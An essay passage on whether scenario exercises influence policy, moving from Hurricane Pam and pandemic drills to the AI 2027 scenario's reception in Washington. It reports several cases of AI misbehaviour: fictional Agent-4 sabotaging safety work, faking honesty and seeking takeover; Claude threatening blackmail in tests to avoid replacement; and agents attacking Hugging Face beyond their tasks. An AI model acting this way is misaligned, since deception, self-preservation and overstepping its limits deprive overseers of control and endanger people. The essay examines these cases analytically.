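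More than 300 people took part, from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies and 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties). According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), the director of FEMA, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans did not take part. The participants produced a 120-page draft plan within weeks. FEMA then postponed the next session, planned for September 2004, because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel. The workshops resumed in late July 2005, and the last one ended five days before Katrina struck.

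Officials did use the draft plan. In briefing slides two days before landfall, FEMA compared Katrina with Pam and predicted that Katrina would be worse. A night manager at the federal response center emailed her director that she and her colleagues had searched the plan and found federal tasks that nobody had dealt with. Rescue crews took people to high ground and doctors screened them at staging areas, as planned in the workshops. The evidence linking the exercise to specific actions is stronger here than in the other cases.

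The plan failed where it required several governments to act at once. At the July 2005 workshop, participants agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before a storm. They also judged that planning for moving people was less than 10% done, and the city's emergency chief told them he lacked qualified drivers. No level of government followed through. During Katrina, rescuers left many people on dry ground, where they were stranded for days without food or water because no buses came.

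The president of the company that ran the workshops told a Senate committee that the Pam exercise had helped save lives. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the committee also concluded that the exercise had improved the response, and that the response would have been far better if the exercise had been finished earlier.

### Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Clade X, an exercise about an engineered virus, in May 2018, and co-hosted Event 201, an exercise about a new coronavirus, in October 2019. Event 201 is famous because of its timing, which also makes it useless as a test of whether exercises change policy. The CDC learned of the real virus about ten weeks later, on December 30, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022), and no government could have rebuilt its stockpiles in that time.

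Crimson Contagion is a better test because the US government ran it. In August 2019, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council spent four days responding to a simulated outbreak of a new strain of bird flu. In the scenario, 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to KFF Health News' *Government Pandemic Simulations Over Past Year Highlighted U.S. Vulnerabilities*.

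HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that HHS, which was supposed to lead the response, had no means of assigning tasks to other departments. HHS would also need more than $10 billion immediately, which it did not have. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same imports. In the exercise, schools closed at different times in different states, which confused the participants.

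The official in charge of Crimson Contagion signed his summary on December 9, three weeks before the CDC heard of the virus. The lack of time is a fair excuse for not acting on the exercise, but less so for the government as a whole, because HHS wrote that the exercise had "confirmed" these gaps, which suggests they were already known. Congress had heard many warnings too. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *If 167 hearings didn’t prepare Congress for the COVID pandemic, what will?* (2022), a researcher named Carlin says the hearings revealed gaps, but many of them followed outbreaks and many relevant committees never held one. Britain had more time. It ran two exercises in 2016 and another in 2018, and *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* notes that all three exposed gaps.

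A *New York Times* investigation, which Pulse Uganda republished as *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, says the problem was that officials did the planning "many layers down in the bureaucracy". The urgency never seemed to reach the top of the government or Congress. The National Security Council took part, but that was evidently not enough to change this.

Another explanation is that officials practiced for the wrong disease. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* suggests that influenza exercises may have shaped what decision-makers expected and so left them less prepared for other viruses. This could plausibly explain mistaken expectations about details such as how the disease spreads, but not the shortage of masks or HHS's lack of money and authority, which would have mattered in any severe outbreak.

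### What separated the cases

| Case | Most senior people reached | Policy and money beforehand | Real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | The president | Existing deterrence policy | None |
| *WarGames* | The president | Experts' warnings, no directive | None needed |
| Dark Winter | The vice president, after September 11 | A $343 million vaccine contract | Terrorist attacks within months, but no smallpox |
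| Hurricane Pam | Working-level officials; top leaders absent | An unfinished plan and little money | The disaster itself, after 13 months |
| Crimson Contagion | National Security Council | Plans, but no $10 billion | The disaster itself, after about 4 months |

A powerful audience helped but was not enough, since Reagan watched both films and changed policy after only one. The cost and complexity of the response seem to matter more. Reagan could order a study by asking a question, and the CDC could enlarge its vaccine order by renegotiating with one company. Getting buses to New Orleans required a city, a state and several federal agencies to act together, and preparing for a pandemic that might not happen required Congress to spend billions.

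Funding tended to come after a related shock that left time to prepare, a pattern the table only partly captures. Money for smallpox vaccine followed the attacks of 2001. A near miss in 1998 prompted the planning for Pam, and the Asian tsunami of December 2004 helped revive it. FEMA's former head of response recalled that the agency's director came back from Asia "obsessed with catastrophic events" and then supported more funding. Katrina and COVID-19 also got officials' attention, but by then it was too late to prepare. A scenario writer who wants to change policy might therefore benefit from having a costed proposal ready for the next near miss.

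Five cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, and they are a biased sample because they are famous. People remember *WarGames* because it led to a directive, and the Hurricane Pam exercise because Katrina came after it. Exercises that changed nothing, about disasters that never happened, are usually forgotten. Famous cases therefore exaggerate both how often scenarios change policy and how often they match later events.

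There are also records of less famous exercises. *Emergency Preparedness*, a report by the US government's auditors (GAO), lists corrective actions from a 2010 national exercise that departments had not completed by November 2014. *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union* covers all 17 exercises in a European Commission database and two reviews of the response to the 2009 flu pandemic, which together produced 357 recommendations. A fairer measure of influence would start from a list like that and count how many recommendations governments had carried out five years later, and how many of those they would have carried out anyway.

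## What happened when AI scenarios reached policymakers?

*AI 2027* is the AI scenario whose path into government is easiest to trace. Vice President JD Vance almost certainly read it, its lead author later testified to the Senate, and a White House adviser was reportedly angry about it. These events show that the scenario got attention in government. Showing that it changed an official's beliefs would require knowing what the official thought before and after reading it. Showing that it changed policy is harder still, and the four checks applied to *WarGames* and Hurricane Pam are a reasonable standard for AI scenarios too.

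### The plot of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the scenario on April 3, 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever real company is ahead in AI. OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that can do AI research, so each system helps to create the next. The scenario uses a multiplier to show how many times faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve than they would if its staff worked without AI.

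| Date in the story | Newest system | Multiplier | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Skilled users automate routine parts of their jobs |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Chinese spies steal the system |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | AI takes over all the coding at OpenBrain |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 | The White House concentrates on winning an arms race |
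| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them |

Agent-4 turns out badly because OpenBrain's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded answers that only looked honest as much as honest ones. Agent-4 therefore treats its rules as a company might treat annoying regulations, and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. The researchers notice that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety work when random noise disrupts their thinking, as if they had been sabotaging it. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation.

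The story splits in October 2027. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

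In the "race" ending, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions for a pause, but the president turns them down because America is winning. American and Chinese AI systems then persuade their own governments to build new weapons against each other. In 2029 the two sides make peace and replace their systems with a jointly designed one, which secretly serves the interests of the AIs it replaced. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

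In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them contradicting each other and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then, so OpenBrain loses its lead. The president makes up for this by closing the five nearest American rivals' projects and moving most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligent system that its researchers think is safe, though they can't be certain.

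A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls that system. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview about the group's later work, summarize the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so the second is hopeful only compared with the first.

A reader named Wei Dai found a weak point in the story just after the committee's vote. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could have learned that the researchers had caught it, and Wei Dai asked why it would let them lock its memory. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, called this a good objection, according to the AI Futures Project. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, or that the committee might decide without its knowledge. He also conceded that readers could take the problem as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending. An official who concludes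 from that ending that a cautious vote would be enough may be relying on the less plausible part of the story.

### A claim to accuracy

The AI Futures Project wrote "Our goal is predictive accuracy" on its scenario's front page, whereas many scenario writers avoid blame for wrong dates by saying that they are not predicting anything. It pointed to an August 2021 scenario in which Kokotajlo foresaw $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. In a footnote, it denied trying to make its own scenario come true by predicting it, and said it hoped the events would not happen.

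The group also invited bets. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the group's $100 that the new scenario would be less accurate than the 2021 one, as judged in April 2028 by a panel that may include Philip Tetlock. The bets let critics hold the group to its predictions, and make it hard for the group to use Kahn's defense that even an unrealistic scenario can help a discussion.

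### Vance reads "the paper"

Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website, and its authors had spoken at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Its most important reader was Vice President JD Vance. In May, Douthat (2025) interviewed him in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* and mentioned that the podcast's previous guest had predicted imminent doom from AI. Vance replied, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

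Vance did not name the paper or its author. The guest was almost certainly Kokotajlo, whose interview with Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, had come out six days earlier. Later accounts have made the remark sound more definite than it was. For example, the AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vance "name-checked" the scenario.

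It is harder to say what Vance took from it. He expected AI to make most workers more productive rather than replace them, as he said cash machines had done for bank tellers. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* gave him credit for engaging with the subject at all but argued that this view was complacent, since the number of bank tellers has fallen by about half since 2007. Still, his optimism about jobs doesn't show that he rejected the scenario, in which unemployment rises by only one percentage point in the year to October 2027. Vance said he worried most about loneliness, including teenagers preferring chatbots to people. He also feared that AI might make bank accounts impossible to secure.

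When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The majority on the fictional committee makes the same argument, but Vance could easily have picked it up elsewhere, and the interview doesn't show what he thought before he encountered the scenario. The episode is good evidence that the scenario got a very senior official's attention, but it provides no evidence that the scenario changed his mind or any policy.

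### A House hearing without the scenario

A month later, on June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held what the forecaster Peter Wildeford called "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", quoted in Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. The hearing would have been a natural place to bring up *AI 2027* if it had become a common reference in Washington. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), contains no spoken mention of the scenario or its authors, although it leaves out the witnesses' written statements.

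Committee members also used other stories. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip of people fighting a rogue AI army and said it came from *The Matrix*, though Mowshowitz says it didn't. He and Neal Dunn, a Republican, also asked about laboratory tests by Anthropic. In one test, set at a fictional company, Anthropic's model Claude read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose him. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told Dunn not to worry, because American companies publish such research, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better."

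Those tests are short invented scenarios. Unlike in *AI 2027*, a real model's output determined what happened next, so a member of Congress could cite the result as a finding. This may be why the tests were easier to use in a hearing than a long, entirely invented narrative.

The central idea of *AI 2027* did come up. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked how the United States should handle AI that can do its own research. Clark answered that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, called that kind of self-improvement a "very clear red line". But safety researchers had worried about automated AI research for years, as the AI Futures Project notes in the scenario, and Clark's employer had its own reasons to think about it. Without a record of where Moran got his question, we can't credit the scenario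 for the attention the risk received at the hearing.

### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025, the authors' longer timelines set off a public argument. Marcus declared that its own co-creator had postponed the scenario. He had disliked it from the start, calling it fiction rather than science, and he made three further criticisms.

His first objection was that the future would almost certainly not unfold as described. That is true of any detailed story, so it is little evidence about the underlying danger. His second was that such stories are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors pay more for a company that seems close to achieving something enormous. The writers' intentions don't fully answer this, since a story can help a company raise money even if its writers want the company to slow down.

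The third charge matters most here. Marcus wrote that the country had built its entire national policy on AI around the idea that artificial general intelligence was imminent, and that Washington had picked up many of the essay's talking points. If he is right, *AI 2027* would be a striking case of a scenario that changed policy. But he names no policy decision and cites no document linking one to the scenario. Company executives had also been predicting that artificial general intelligence was imminent, and *AI 2027* quotes three of them on its first page. People who admire a scenario and people who blame it both have a motive to exaggerate its influence.

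Marcus also reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". The phrase is Marcus's and may be stronger than what Krishnan said. If the account is roughly right, at least one adviser had taken 2027 as a firm date and trusted the authors less when he learned it wasn't. This is the closest case in this history to a documented change of belief.

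They replied that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. On November 22 the AI Futures Project added a note saying so to the front page. It had already written, a few weeks after publication, that its median was later than its most likely year, partly because a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan or public unrest could delay AI.

The authors are right about what they said, but a busy official would have seen a title with a year in it and a promise of accuracy. The correction on the front page came more than seven months after publication. Marcus replaced one forecast with a more confident one when he wrote that artificial general intelligence was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". That term ends in January 2029. In September 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

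### How the dates have held up

Early checks found that progress was somewhat slower than the scenario had predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from the autumn of 2025, put progress about a month behind the predictions for the middle of that year, which included scores of 65% on a test of basic computer tasks and 85% on a test of fixing software. AI Futures Project's harsher assessment of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

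The two results are closer than they look. At 65% of the pace, something expected three months after publication would arrive after 4.6 months, about seven weeks late. The delay is longer for later events. The committee's vote, set 30 months after publication, would come after 46 months, in early 2029.

Then progress sped up. In the story, better algorithms account for about half of all progress, so quadrupling the pace of algorithmic progress roughly doubles the overall pace. OpenBrain reaches that doubled pace in March 2027. In October 2026, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which would put Anthropic about five months ahead of OpenBrain. The comparison is rough. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic would be about on the scenario's schedule. METR also measured the speedup from a period when AI was already helping, so the two multipliers have different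 baselines. Still, a reader who dismissed the scenario in November 2025 because its dates had slipped would have been badly prepared for autumn 2026.

AI 2027 was less accurate about how companies and AI systems would behave. It put one company three to nine months ahead of the rest. An early critic, Max Harms, objected that several companies would race one another, and by September 2026 Kokotajlo himself was describing a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. In the scenario, the first AI system caught working against its makers does nothing dramatic because it gains more by seeming trustworthy, but the real systems that alarmed the Senate acted much less subtly.

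### The alarm of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, posted that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Several current employees publicly agreed. Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

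Their ideas varied widely:

- Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.
- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, which most of Solender's sources thought had a decent chance.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session.

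House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had four working days left before the election, and the only AI-related bill they had scheduled was about data centers. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Solender's report documents much attention and several proposals, but no change in policy by that date.

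In *AI 2027*, an insider alerts the public to the danger in October 2027, and the government joins the company's decision-making within the month. The real insiders spoke up 13 months earlier than the fictional one, but Congress's first response was much slower than the government's in the story. Writers who need a government to act at the branch point should probably allow more time for it to do so.

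Coxon's warning had no plot and no branch point, yet it drew a faster response from Congress than any recorded for *AI 2027*. Some of the difference must come from who was speaking. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left, which made it hard to accuse him of marketing. He also described what people inside a leading company believed, while *AI 2027* contains only an imagined account of it. The comparison is imperfect because Coxon spoke 17 months later, when AI was far more capable, and some of the members who reacted may already have read the scenario. Solender mentions neither scenarios nor the recent cyber incidents as a cause of the reaction.

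### Kokotajlo at the Senate

The incidents were central to Kokotajlo's five-minute statement three weeks later, on September 30, to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. He described how about a thousand AI agents calling themselves the "Swarm" had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said the agents had scored reasonably well on alignment tests, yet carried out the attack knowing it was outside their assigned tasks.

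He did not mention *AI 2027*, but anyone who has read it will recognize parts of his argument. He said that people now manage AI workers and would soon be more like a board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations of what the company was doing. The scenario uses the same comparison for OpenBrain's staff in September 2027. He also warned that companies were losing the ability to follow an AI's reasoning by reading it, as he had predicted. From the scenario he had a detailed account of why one incident might matter, and senators were probably more willing to hear it because the incident had actually happened.

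The scenario made him much better known, which may have helped get him invited to testify. But a subcommittee worried about rogue AI could have invited him for his background alone. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned after losing confidence in the company, and the press had covered his departure in 2024.

### Proposals, and scenarios written for governments

A scenario can also leave its authors with a policy ready for the moment officials start asking. The AI Futures Project had one. It had published *AI 2040*, its plan for a deal with China, less than three months before the hearing. In his spoken statement, however, Kokotajlo didn't ask for the deal. He asked for two things that the United States could do alone:

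- Make AI companies far more open about what happens inside them. He complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises.
- Move computing power away from automating AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly spend about half of theirs on AI research and development, and he suggested cutting that to something like 10%.

The first proposal resembles the openness that *AI 2040* requires of companies, so writing the scenario may have helped him prepare. Both proposals fit the regret he had expressed in August that the story skipped over domestic regulation. The second has an advantage over most policy proposals because he said what would show it was working: a visible slowdown in progress toward automated research. The statement shows that the Senate heard these ideas from a scenario writer, but not that any senator adopted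 them.

Scenarios that governments commission or write themselves can influence policy without any of this publicity. A British department could test a plan against the Government Office for Science's five futures, find a weakness and fix it, and nobody outside would know. The Centre for Future Generations could also influence policy quietly in Brussels. In its Plateau scenario, Europe builds on open-source AI while American investment stalls, a future that many European officials would welcome. That appeal might attract readers, but it might also lead them to prepare for the future they like best.

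Publishing such scenarios or holding workshops on them shows, at most, that they received attention. The benefits agency from the first example would have better evidence of the scenario's influence if its records contained the old plan, the scenario in which that plan failed, and the dated decision to keep 300 extra staff on call. An auditor could then ask whether the agency would have hired them without the scenario.
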